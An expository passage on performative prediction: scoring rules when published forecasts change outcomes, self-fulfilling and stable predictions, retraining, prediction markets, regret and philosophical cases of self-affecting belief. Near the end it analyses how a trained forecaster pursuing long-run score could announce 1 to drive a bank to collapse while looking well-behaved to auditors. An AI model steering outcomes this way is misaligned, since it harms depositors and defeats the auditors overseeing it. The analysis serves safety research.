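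The other drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. With K = 30, the forecaster's stake grows by a factor of about ten trillion as its announcement goes from 0 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the score lost to the same small error at two true probabilities, and find that the loss at 2/3 is e^(K/6) times the loss at 1/2. For an influence of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula for K makes this ratio about 360.

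Even this ratio is too low, because the paper's formula makes K half as large as it should be and so guarantees only that the error is within twice the tolerance. With the correct K, the ratio is about 131,000. (This measures errors as the paper does, by the Euclidean distance between pairs of probabilities. If the tolerance of 0.01 applies to the single probability, K is 50 and the ratio is about 4,160.) An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2, since errors near 1/2 would hardly affect its score. A human expert paid by the rule would need to have thousands of dollars at stake near 2/3 for every few cents near 1/2.

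Theorem 6 shows that some such imbalance is unavoidable. Suppose the probability of the event falls as the announcement rises, with a slope of −L, and the only self-fulfilling prediction is r. A rule that meets the tolerance must make the best report close to r. But if the forecaster gains when the event happens, it is tempted to announce a slightly lower number, which makes the event more likely. The report near r can win only if the stake is noticeably larger there than at the lower number. Because r could be almost anywhere, the stake must keep growing by at least a fixed proportion over each short stretch, like compound interest. With an influence of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, it must grow by at least 29% for every 2.7 percentage points. (If the forecaster gains when the event doesn't happen, the same argument runs in the other direction.)

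By the theorem, this growth implies a lower limit on how much the penalty for a small misreport must vary. At a tolerance of 0.01, the highest penalty across nearly the whole range of probabilities must be at least about three times the lowest. This limit is weak, so there might be a rule whose penalties vary less than those of the exponential one. At a tolerance of 0.001, the required ratio is about 8 × 10¹⁸, and no one could pay a forecaster on that scale.

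In machine learning, a more familiar way to bring the best-scoring and stable solutions together is to add a regularisation term that penalises extreme parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues reject it here because the resulting score would no longer be proper, meaning it would reward misreporting even when forecasts have no influence on the outcome.

### Why a third outcome matters

Tuning the scoring rule works for binary forecasts because the forecaster can only misreport in the direction of its stake, by moving probability between the event and its absence. With three outcomes, it can misreport the probability of one outcome to influence another.

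For example, an election might have three candidates, A, B and C, where A and B draw on the same voters and always have equal chances of winning. If a forecast puts A ahead of B, some of B's supporters turn to C. C's probability of winning is 60%, plus 0.15 points for each percentage point by which A leads B in the forecast. The only self-fulfilling forecast gives A and B 20% each and C 60%. But under the quadratic rule, the best report is about 25% for A, 13% for B and 62% for C, which makes the true probabilities about 19%, 19% and 62%. The forecaster is right about C but invents a gap between A and B because the gap makes C's victory more certain.

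A principal who knew about this reaction could use a rule that penalizes errors in the split between A and B more heavily. Theorem 7 shows that no single rule can do this for every reaction. For any limit on the forecaster's influence, there is some error that every proper rule for three outcomes must sometimes allow.

The proof treats each forecast over three outcomes as a point in a triangle, and G as a bowl above the triangle. The bowl's height at a point is the expected score of an honest report there, so a contour of the bowl joins forecasts with equal honest scores. The expected score of a misreport is the height, above the true probabilities, of the plane that touches the bowl at the reported point. This plane is level along the contour, so the forecaster loses little by moving its report along a nearly straight contour. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that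 shifts the true probabilities uphill in response to this move. The gain from the shift and the loss from the misreport are both proportional to the steepness of the bowl, so the principal can't fix the problem by making the bowl steeper.

The principal can't instead give the contours sharp bends everywhere. Because G is convex, one of its contours must enclose a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and touch it at some point. Near that point, a sharp bend would cut into the circle, so the forecaster has room to move along the contour.

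When the influence L is small, the proof shows that an error of about 0.013L, measured as a Euclidean distance, is unavoidable. The quadratic rule keeps the error below about 0.82L. For an influence of 0.1, these figures are 0.0013 and 0.082, so the theorem rules out arbitrary accuracy but does not rule out rules that are much better than the quadratic one.

### Fining the forecaster

Chan leaves the scoring rule as it is and adds a fine for lying. His example is a financial institution that misreports an economic figure and could have its documents subpoenaed by an investigator. He assumes that an audit is more likely to expose a large lie than a small one, and models the expected fine as a cost multiplied by a Bregman divergence, one of a family of distance measures that includes the squared distance.

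The distance runs from the announcement p to p₀, the probability of the event before anyone hears the forecast. Chan's two reaction functions also start from p₀. His drift model is the linear reaction of the ballot example, f(p) = ap + (1 − a)p₀, where a = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.7. The general form of his reversion model is

f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p₀, where w = 4(p − 0.5)².

Under drift and the quadratic rule, an expected fine of k(p − p₀)² adds 2k to the denominator in Chan's formula for the best report. If k is above 2a − 1, the best report is

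p₀ + a(2p₀ − 1)/(2k + 2 − 4a),

again within the limits of 0 and 1. With p₀ = 0.7, different fines have these effects:

| Size of fine k | Best report when a = 0.3 | Best report when a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.743 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.702 |

A large fine makes the report nearly honest and also limits steering. At a = 0.9, a fine of size 10 lowers the measure's chance of passing from 0.97 to about 0.718. The fine works because it depends on the distance from the original probability. A rule that only kept the announcement close to f(p) would achieve much less here, because announcing 1 is already nearly accurate.

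Chan also computed best reports for the standard quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector. Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical rules gave reports closer to p₀ than the logarithmic rule did. Under drift, none of the three gave the closest reports for every value of p₀. A principal who doesn't know how people will react therefore has little basis for choosing among them.

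He proposes that the principal stop scoring the forecaster and pay it a flat fee instead, while keeping the audit. The forecaster can then affect only the expected fine, which is lowest at p = p₀. It has no stake in the event, so it has no reason to influence it.

However, p₀ may be the wrong target. Under drift, announcing p₀ leaves the probability unchanged, so p₀ is also the self-fulfilling prediction, but under reversion it usually isn't. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. Announcing 0.9 makes the candidate's supporters complacent, and the probability falls to 0.644. The accurate public forecast is about 0.777. Chan's audit would fine a forecaster for announcing 0.777 but not for announcing 0.9, which is wrong by almost 26 percentage points. A principal who wants to know how the election would go without the forecast might accept this, but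 someone who has to act on the published number would be badly misled.

The audit also requires the auditor to know p₀, and an auditor who knew p₀ would not need a forecaster. Chan acknowledges that without this knowledge, a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. In a more realistic version, the auditor would use subpoenaed documents to find out what the forecaster believed and compare the announcement with that belief. But a forecaster on a flat fee would then earn as much by honestly reporting an ignorant guess as by doing careful research. Chan notes that a good scheme should reward learning too. He also doubts that every departure from p₀ counts as manipulation, because some forecasters will change the probability whatever they say.

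### Scoring only the divergence

The entropy term creates the incentive to misreport, so Boeken and colleagues propose removing it and scoring only the divergence. In the ballot example, the expected loss under the quadratic rule is then 0.49(p − 0.7)², which is lowest at the honest report of 0.7.

The principal can't compute the entropy directly, because only the forecaster knows f, and one outcome isn't enough to estimate it. Whatever the principal pays after a single event, the expected payment is a straight-line function of the true probability q, whereas the entropy q(1 − q) is curved. The principal therefore needs at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. (Another way to cancel the entropy is to subtract a rival's score on the same event.)

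Suppose the event can happen in each of n trials under a forecast of p, and it happens in a fraction m of them. Boeken and colleagues show that

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly (q − p)². For example, let the forecast be 0.6 and let the event happen in seven of ten trials. The average quadratic penalty is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. The unbiased estimate of the entropy is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10/9, or about 0.233. Subtracting it leaves about −0.013, and the formula gives the same result: 0.01 − 0.21/9.

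An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself can't. If the true probability q equals a forecast p of 0.6, the estimates must average zero, so some of them must be negative. With two trials, the formula reduces to the product of the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each error averages q − p, and because the trials are independent, the product averages (q − p)². With more trials, the formula averages this product over all pairs.

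Subtracting m(1 − m) without the correction would leave (m − p)², which looks more natural but still contains 1/n of the entropy, so some incentive to steer remains. With ten trials in the ballot example, the best report would be about 0.712, with an error of about 0.9 percentage points. Boeken and colleagues simulated samples of 2 to 46 observations and confirmed that this simpler estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

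They give a similar estimator for numerical outcomes such as temperatures. It is based on the energy score, which uses average distances to compare the forecast with what happened, and it estimates how unpredictable the outcomes were from the distances between pairs of observed outcomes. The logarithmic rule has no exact counterpart for any fixed number of trials, because the average of any quantity computed from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in q, and Shannon entropy is not. A principal who uses that rule has to accept some bias.

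The trials must be independent and share the same reaction function. A hospital that gives many similar patients the same risk estimate might meet both conditions, but an election or a run on a particular bank happens once. Pooling similar events doesn't always help. If ten towns vote on the same measure and the national mood leads them all to the same result, m is always 0 or 1. The estimate then equals the ordinary quadratic penalty for one vote, and the institute goes back to announcing 0.85.

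The entropy term rewards a forecaster both for making the world more predictable and for knowing more about it, so removing the term also removes a reason to be well informed. Suppose it rains with probability 0.1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half, and a forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, announcing these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for announcing 0.3 every day. If the principal groups days by the announced number, both ways of forecasting have an expected divergence of zero. A principal who can also tell the two kinds of day apart can restore the incentive by scoring them separately. For conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues score separately for each of the listener's actions, which requires at least two outcomes per action.

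If some accurate forecast exists, this method gives the lowest expected loss only to accurate forecasts. The divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero exactly when f(p) = p, so every self-fulfilling prediction has an expected loss of zero. The newspaper gets this same expected loss whether it prints 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the score gives it no reason to prefer a bank run or to prevent one. But the score also doesn't discourage the newspaper from choosing among these forecasts for other reasons. For example, an owner who has bet against the bank can print 0.9 without increasing the newspaper's expected loss.

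Even with one self-fulfilling prediction, the score may not restrain such an owner much. If people follow the ballot forecast with a slope of 0.9, announcing that the measure is certain to pass raises its chances from 0.7 to 0.97, and the expected loss is only 0.0009. For an honest forecast of 0.7, the estimate of the loss from ten trials has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The principal would need to average about 1,200 batches of ten trials before the standard error fell to 0.0009.

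## Stable predictions and the learning processes that reach them

Boeken and colleagues' divergence score makes honesty optimal by changing what the principal rewards. Another approach keeps an ordinary scoring rule but has the forecaster treat the outcome probability as fixed, which removes the influence term G′(p)f′(p) from the forecaster's calculation.

Recall that a prediction p\* is stable if

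S(p\*, f(p\*)) ≥ S(p, f(p\*)) for every p.

For a score-optimal prediction, the right-hand side would be S(p, f(p)).

Under a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-fulfilling ones. Treutlein and Hudson, two of the researchers behind the Oesterheld paper, give a short proof in a post on the AI Alignment Forum:

- If f(p\*) = p\*, then S(p, f(p\*)) = S(p, p\*), which is highest at p = p\* because the rule is proper. So p\* is stable.
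- If p\* is stable, it maximizes S(p, f(p\*)). Under a strictly proper rule only p = f(p\*) does that, so p\* = f(p\*).

In the ballot example, the honest report of 0.7 is stable, but the score-optimal report of 0.85 is not. Reporting 0.85 makes the measure pass with probability 0.745, and if that probability were held fixed, the best report would be 0.745.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the difference as a game. The forecaster picks p to maximize S(p, q), and a second player picks q to match f(p). If they move simultaneously, the only equilibria have p = q = f(p). If the forecaster moves first and can count on the second player to respond, it picks the score-optimal prediction instead. (Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about beliefs that affect their own truth.)

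Stable predictions are also easier to verify than score-optimal ones. In the bank example, the newspaper can check that 0.1 is stable just by printing it and seeing how often runs follow. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that checking whether a prediction is score-optimal would require knowing what every other announcement would have done.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. It publishes a risk estimate for a year, records how often runs occur, and retrains its model on that year's data. Under a strictly proper rule the new model announces the frequency that the old one brought about, so the update rule is

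p_{t+1} = f(p_t).

If this process settles down and f is continuous, it settles on a self-fulfilling prediction. In the bank example, that prediction depends on where the process starts:

| Retrainings | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

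The slopes of f explain the drift. Near a stable prediction, each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and that prediction by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small gaps shrink at both, but more slowly at 0.9. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so each retraining widens a small gap by about 22.5%. The prediction 0.6 is still stable by the definition above, because a model that announces exactly 0.6 will stay there, but retraining never leads to it from anywhere nearby. Every start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every start above it leads to 0.9. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of 0.1 and 0.9.

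So if the newspaper's first model learns from a crisis in which 70% of similar banks suffered runs, its forecasts will climb towards 0.9 and most of the banks will fail. If it learns from a milder crisis with a rate of 50%, most of the banks will survive. Either result can happen without anyone at the newspaper wanting it, and the model scores equally well in both cases, with a quadratic penalty of 0.09.

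Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, who introduced the term performative prediction in 2020, proved a condition under which repeated retraining must converge to a single model. Their theorem covers any model with parameters θ and a loss ℓ. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, state the theorem with the same three constants as the earlier curvature bound: γ for the least curvature of the loss, β for how strongly its gradient responds to the data, and ε for how strongly the data respond to the model. The theorem measures shifts in the data by the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

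Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and after t rounds the distance to that model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance.

For a single probability under the quadratic penalty, ρ is the steepest slope of f. In the bank example, ρ is about 1.245, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the ballot example, ρ is 0.3, so five retrainings remove more than 99% of any initial error.

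Retraining can also undo a score maximizer's steering. With a slope of 0.9, retraining moves the ballot forecast from the score-optimal announcement of 1 to 0.97, then 0.943, and eventually back to 0.7. This is slow, taking 22 rounds to remove 90% of the error.

Without continuity, retraining may never settle. In the navigation example, jams have probability 0.7 if the service announces less than 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between announcing 0.7 and 0.1, and each forecast is wrong by 60 percentage points. Such cutoffs are common. Farina and Perdomo mention physicians who treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so the actual risk changes abruptly at that threshold.

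### Gradient descent with the outcome held fixed

Developers usually train models by making many small adjustments instead of solving for the best model each time. Suppose a system announces p, an outcome y occurs, and the training procedure moves p in the direction that would have improved S(p, y). The procedure treats y as fixed, even though the announcement affected it. Machine-learning software can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the optimizer treat a quantity as constant.

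Treutlein and Hudson show that the average adjustment follows the slope G″(p)(f(p) − p). This is the slope of the expected score without the influence term. For the quadratic rule, where G″(p) = 2, the average update is

p_{t+1} = p_t + 2α(f(p_t) − p_t),

where α is the step size and the procedure cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. In the ballot example, a system that starts at the score-optimal report of 0.85 moves down, because the measure passes only 74.5% of the time. It stops at 0.7.

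This process converges to a self-fulfilling prediction p\* if it starts nearby, the steps are small enough and f′(p\*) is below 1. Retraining needs the slope to be between −1 and 1, so small steps help when people react strongly against a forecast. Suppose drivers' reactions are f(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.163 and 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Gradient descent with α = 0.1 goes from 0.6 to 0.55, 0.525 and 0.513, and converges to 0.5. But small steps don't make the forecast of 0.6 in the bank example stable, because the slope there is above 1. Nearby predictions still move away from it, and the two basins stay the same.

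In practice the system learns from individual outcomes rather than from f(p), so chance also affects which forecast it settles on. If a bank-run forecast starts at 0.55, a step size of α = 0.05 moves it a tenth of the way towards each outcome. Two bank runs in a row, which have a probability of about 32%, raise the forecast to 0.636. From there it tends to drift to 0.9, although it started in the basin of 0.1.

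Training on an average of past outcomes has similar results. Treutlein and Hudson analyse Stuart Armstrong's proposed "backwards-facing oracle", which is trained to minimize its average loss over all outcomes so far. If f is continuous and the forecasts converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1, that number is self-fulfilling under the usual smooth scoring rules.

These results depend on what the training procedure differentiates, and some common procedures restore the incentive to steer. A policy-gradient method tries different announcements and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since each score reflects the outcome that the announcement helped cause, the method increases S(p, f(p)) and moves toward 0.85 in the ballot example. Q-learning has the same incentive because it estimates the expected score of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest estimate. Two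 systems with the same scoring rule and data can therefore end up with different forecasts if only one training procedure takes into account how the forecast affects the outcome.

### Markets with many small traders

Gradient training drops the influence term, and a market can shrink it by dividing influence among many people. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, trader i announces p_i and has a share w_i of the market's capital. The market forecast p̂ is the weighted average of the announcements, the event happens with probability f(p̂), and a proper scoring rule pays each trader. All traders know f. In any equilibrium where each trader makes a definite announcement,

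|f(p̂) − p_i| ≤ w_i |f′(p̂)| |G′(p_i)| / G″(p_i).

This is the earlier bound on the error of a single forecaster, multiplied by the trader's share. The trader still has a stake in the outcome but can hardly affect it. With equal traders and the quadratic rule, the ballot example gives:

| Number of traders | Market forecast | Probability that the measure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
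| 2 | 0.755 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

Unequal shares complicate this. Suppose one trader holds half the capital and thousands of others share the rest. The large trader announces about 0.745, and the market forecast is 0.726. The small traders all announce 0.708, which is the actual probability that the measure passes, so each of them is more accurate than the market. If voters read the small traders' forecasts instead of the market's, however, those forecasts would drive the outcome and the model would no longer describe the market.

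The model doesn't show that an equilibrium always exists, that traders will find one, or which forecast the market will reach when several could come true. With many tiny traders, 0.1 and 0.9 are both nearly equilibria in the bank example, and a trader who expects everyone else to announce 0.9 does best by announcing it too. The model also assumes that traders' only stake is their score. A trader who has also bet against the bank's shares may be willing to lose money in the prediction market to push its forecast above 0.6.

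### Learning without regret

Another way to describe a good learner is by its regret, which is how much better some alternative would have scored over the same period. The choice of alternative determines what kind of forecast the learner ends up with.

Treutlein and Hudson measure the forecaster's regret against an expert who knows the true probability f(p_t) in each round but is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's announcements produced. They prove that, when f is continuous and scores don't vary too much, average regret falls to zero if and only if the average error |f(p_t) − p_t| does. The forecasts needn't converge, so a newspaper that printed 0.1 in some years and 0.9 in others would have no regret, regardless of what happened to the banks.

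By contrast, *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) scores the alternative on the outcomes it would have produced. In the ballot example, an honest forecaster has no regret by Treutlein and Hudson's definition but a regret of 0.009 per forecast by this one, since announcing 0.85 would have scored better. A forecaster who announces 0.85 has a regret of 0.011 by Treutlein and Hudson's definition and zero by this one. Minimizing regret can thus produce an honest forecaster or one that steers the outcome, depending on the definition.

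*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the most general result, using a weaker comparison. It compares the learner with the best single model in hindsight, judged on the data that actually arrived. If the learner's average regret against that model goes to zero, then picking one of the learner's past models at random gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The theorem needs no assumption about how people react, because both sides of the comparison use the same data. It covers gradient descent on convex losses and, for losses such as the squared error, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest.

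Stability implies accuracy for a single model under a strictly proper rule, but for a mixture it implies only that no fixed alternative looks better in hindsight. Suppose the navigation service announces the average of all past outcomes. Jams raise the announcement whenever it is below 0.5, and clear roads lower it otherwise. The announcement settles near 0.5, jams occur on half of all days, and no constant forecast would do better on this record. But the true probability on any given day is 0.7 or 0.1, so the service is always wrong by about 20 or 40 percentage points.

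### Accurate forecasts on demand

In 2025, Perdomo proposed randomized forecasts that meet a stricter standard. Their errors must average out on every test in a collection, one of which might give more weight to high forecasts. A forecaster can also find these forecasts efficiently, which the existence proofs of 1954 did not show.

The method uses algorithms for a harder problem, in which an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. An algorithm that works against any adversary also works for any reaction function, including a discontinuous one. Perdomo's example is K29, which looks for a forecast at which the past errors of similar forecasts cancel out. If forecasts near 0.3 have been too low on balance and those near 0.4 too high, K29 searches between 0.3 and 0.4. After n rounds, the forecaster uses one of the n rules, picked at random.

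The error on the tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, as it does when forecasts have no influence. With ten continuous tests and 100,000 observations, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the average error on every test is at most about 0.04. He also proves that for yes-or-no events, forecasts that pass suitable tests are stable under the quadratic rule.

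However, he argues that such forecasts may be undesirable. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above the announcement if the announcement is at most 0.5, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes equally between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test, but its expected penalty is about 0.25, the highest possible for any announcement. Announcing 0 has a penalty of only 0.01, because the event then has a 1% probability. Retraining makes this worse, because an announcement that starts at 0 rises by one point per round until it reaches 0.5, which raises the event's probability from 1% to about 50%.

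Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should actively steer outcomes. His example shows that accuracy alone isn't worth much when people largely follow the forecast. But a low penalty isn't the right reason for choosing an outcome. Announcing 1 has the same penalty of 0.01 as announcing 0, and the difference should matter a great deal to a school forecasting whether a student will graduate. Perdomo notes that one can use a loss function that rewards particular outcomes. The designers would then be asking the system to steer, and they would need to specify which outcomes it should steer toward.

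### How hard stable predictions are to find

For a single probability and a continuous f, finding a self-fulfilling prediction is easy. If the newspaper prints 0.5 and runs follow only 47.6% of the time, some self-fulfilling prediction lies between 0 and 0.5. The newspaper can next try 0.25. Each announcement halves the range, so ten narrow it to about a thousandth if the newspaper observes enough banks each time.

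This halving trick fails when there are many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The paper also proves that any method that learns about people's reactions only by retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case.

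The change at ρ = 1 is sharp. When ρ is just below 1, retraining works, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ). For an accuracy of ε, Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm that still works if ρ exceeds 1 by at most a small multiple of ε⁴, but an excess proportional to ε can already make the problem hard.

The problem remains hard for quadratic losses and linear reactions, but this matters less for probability forecasts because the hard examples need reactions that can push the data outside the range allowed for the model's parameters. If a linear reaction always turns probabilities into probabilities, a forecaster who knows the reaction can find a self-fulfilling prediction quickly by linear programming. Nonlinear reactions over many probabilities can still be hard. These hardness results also describe the worst case, so a particular system may settle quickly even when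 ρ is large.

Mixtures avoid the difficulty but provide only the weaker guarantee. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a method that finds a stable mixture in about d log(1/ε) deployments, whatever the reaction, where d is the number of parameters and ε the tolerance. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general no-regret method needs on the order of a million. The difference matters to a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This doesn't work for the navigation service, because the reaction jumps and no single announcement is stable.

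Stronger reactions to a forecast also increase the data needed. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study forecasts that give a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. If L is the strength of the reaction, the data needed to guarantee this at a stable prediction grows like 1/(1 − L)². That is four times as much data at L = 0.5 as with no reaction, and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. At L = 1 or above, no method can guarantee it for every reaction without sometimes giving a set that includes every possible outcome, which is useless as a forecast.

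The proof uses two almost indistinguishable reactions to an announced probability. In one, the event's actual probability is always slightly above the announcement, up to a limit of, for example, 0.99, which is the only stable prediction. In the other, it is slightly below, down to 0.01, which is again the only stable prediction. Any single announcement produces nearly the same data under both reactions, so a forecaster with limited data can't tell which stable prediction it is moving toward.

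### Is such training free of manipulation?

Treutlein and Hudson prefer oracles trained with a stop-gradient because these oracles report what they believe and don't choose among self-fulfilling predictions according to some goal. The case for the first reason is good when a single forecast converges. The second is true of the update rule, but other people can still steer which prediction the oracle reaches. For example, a newspaper owner who has bet against the bank can get the paper to print 0.9 without ordering it to, by having the first model trained on data from a severe crisis. Ordinary retraining then leads the forecasts to 0.9, where they are accurate.

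Even if nobody interferes, the learning process favours some outcomes over others. It can settle only where people's reactions are weak enough, and it changes the world on the way there. The advice to consult an oracle only where there is a single, good self-fulfilling prediction therefore applies here too. Treutlein and Hudson would also allow consulting one where a self-fulfilling prediction chosen at random would probably be safe. But few depositors would consider a random choice safe in the bank example, because a starting forecast drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a 40% chance of leading to a forecast of 0.9.

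The argument also assumes that the system does what its training rewards. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions. One such objective would be a low total penalty over many rounds. Suppose that the bank forecaster can choose its first announcement and expects the newspaper to retrain it as usual after each forecast. Over ten forecasts, its expected penalties would be:

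| First announcement | Total penalty | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The forecaster would announce 1 and probably destroy the bank. Only the first forecast would be far from the self-fulfilling prediction, and its error would be only 5.4 percentage points. An auditor who checked the later forecasts would find a well-behaved system that becomes steadily more accurate.

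Stop-gradient updates don't reward this plan. After the first announcement, they move the forecast down towards 0.946 and don't account for the lower penalties that follow. The plan would have to come from another process, such as reinforcement learning on the total score or an outer search that keeps the learners that score best over a whole training run. The guarantee covers only the update rule, so developers who rely on it need to know that nothing else in their training rewards long-run scores.

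A system might also anticipate its retraining without caring about its future score. If it has learned that runs happen less often than it forecasts, it could work out where the adjustments will end and print 0.1 immediately. That forecast is accurate, and the system didn't choose it for its effect on the bank. But if its internal calculation happened to start above 0.6, it would print 0.9 instead. Ordinary retraining takes about ten rounds to raise the forecast from 0.7 to 0.88, which gives the newspaper time to notice the trend and stop publishing. If the system does the same calculation internally, the newspaper sees no trend before the high forecast appears.

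## Beliefs that affect their own truth

A polling institute can announce a probability of 0.85 that the measure will pass while privately believing the probability is 0.745. But when a person's own belief changes the odds, the belief that affects the outcome is also the one that has to be accurate. Philosophers disagree about what that person should believe, and their disagreement closely resembles the one about forecasters.

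Beliefs that affect their own truth matter most to accuracy-first epistemology, the view that the rules of rational belief hold because following them helps people get close to the truth. Its defenders apply proper scoring rules, usually the quadratic one, to a person's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Borrowing from decision theory, they hold that a rational person has the credences with the lowest expected penalty, an approach called epistemic decision theory. Early versions assumed, as the standard theory of scoring rules does, that credences don't affect the events they are about. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption and described several cases that seem to count against the approach. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017) defends the approach and works through three of her cases in detail.

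### Leap, Promotion and Imps

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. Counting the effect of his belief, his expected quadratic penalty is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so Bob should be either certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall. If he holds the facts fixed instead, any credence is acceptable. For example, if his credence is 0.7, his chance is also 0.7, and no other credence fits that chance better.

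In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance is 1 − x. Counting the effect of her credence on her chance, her expected penalty is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 0.5. Holding the facts fixed also selects 0.5. At a credence of 0.2, her chance is 0.8, so 0.8 would fit the facts better, but adopting it would lower her chance to 0.2. A credence of 0.5 is the only one that matches the chance it produces. The two standards agree here, as they did about the traffic forecast, because the quadratic rule gives a credence of 0.5 the same penalty whether or not the event happens.

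The hardest case is Imps. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence in the visible child is x, each of them will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. The table shows her expected penalties, assuming that her credences about the other ten match their chances:

| Credence in the visible child | Chance for each other child | Penalty for the visible child | Penalty for the other ten | Total |
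|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily gets the lowest total inaccuracy by denying that the child in front of her exists. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe" because one absurd belief lets her hold ten perfectly accurate ones.

If the facts are held fixed, the visible child is there whatever Emily thinks, so any credence below 1 is a mistake. Emily then cannot improve her credences only if they are 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others. Suppose she has already taken the bribe. With the world as it is, a credence of 1 in all eleven children would have a penalty of zero. But if she adopted those credences, the other children would become less likely to come out, and her expected penalty would rise from 1 to 5.

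### Evidential and causal versions

Decision theorists disagree about how to weigh the possible outcomes of an option. Evidential decision theory uses each outcome's probability given that the person takes the option, while causal decision theory uses the probability the outcome would have if the person were to take the option. The two differ when an option is evidence of an outcome but doesn't help cause it.

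In Greaves's three cases the belief produces the outcome, so both theories favour the score-optimal credences: 0 or 1 in Leap, 0.5 in Promotion and the bribe in Imps. The theories give different results in a modified version of Leap. Suppose confidence doesn't help Bob, but yesterday a psychologist correctly predicted his credence and set the width of the gap so that his chance of making the leap equals it. Given a credence of x, his chance is still x, so the evidential theory again favours 0 and 1. But Bob's belief can't change the width that was already set. If he finds himself with a credence of 0.7, he can infer that his chance is 0.7, and under the causal theory he has no reason to change his credence.

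In this altered case, the evidential theory selects score-optimal credences and the causal theory selects stable ones. This pairing does not hold for forecasts about banks, votes and traffic, because publishing such a forecast causes people to react. A forecaster who reasons causally therefore has as much reason to steer the outcome as one who reasons evidentially.

The closer match for stability is an older rule, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, which weighs every option with the same probabilities. Konek and Levinstein's notation makes the contrast plain. Let I(p, w) be the penalty for credences p if the world turns out to be w. Savage's rule compares credences by the first of these sums, and causal decision theory by the second:

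Σ c(w) I(p, w)

Σ c(w‖p) I(p, w)

Here c(w) is the person's current probability for w, and c(w‖p) is the probability w would have if the person adopted p. If c(w) gives the true chances under the person's current beliefs, the first sum is the expected penalty in the definition of stability.

Savage meant his rule only for options that don't affect the facts. Otherwise, a hungry person should take it as given whether she will eat tonight and never turn on the oven, because gas costs money. So anyone who wants to use the rule for beliefs that do affect the facts has to explain why it works for those beliefs but not for actions like turning on the oven.

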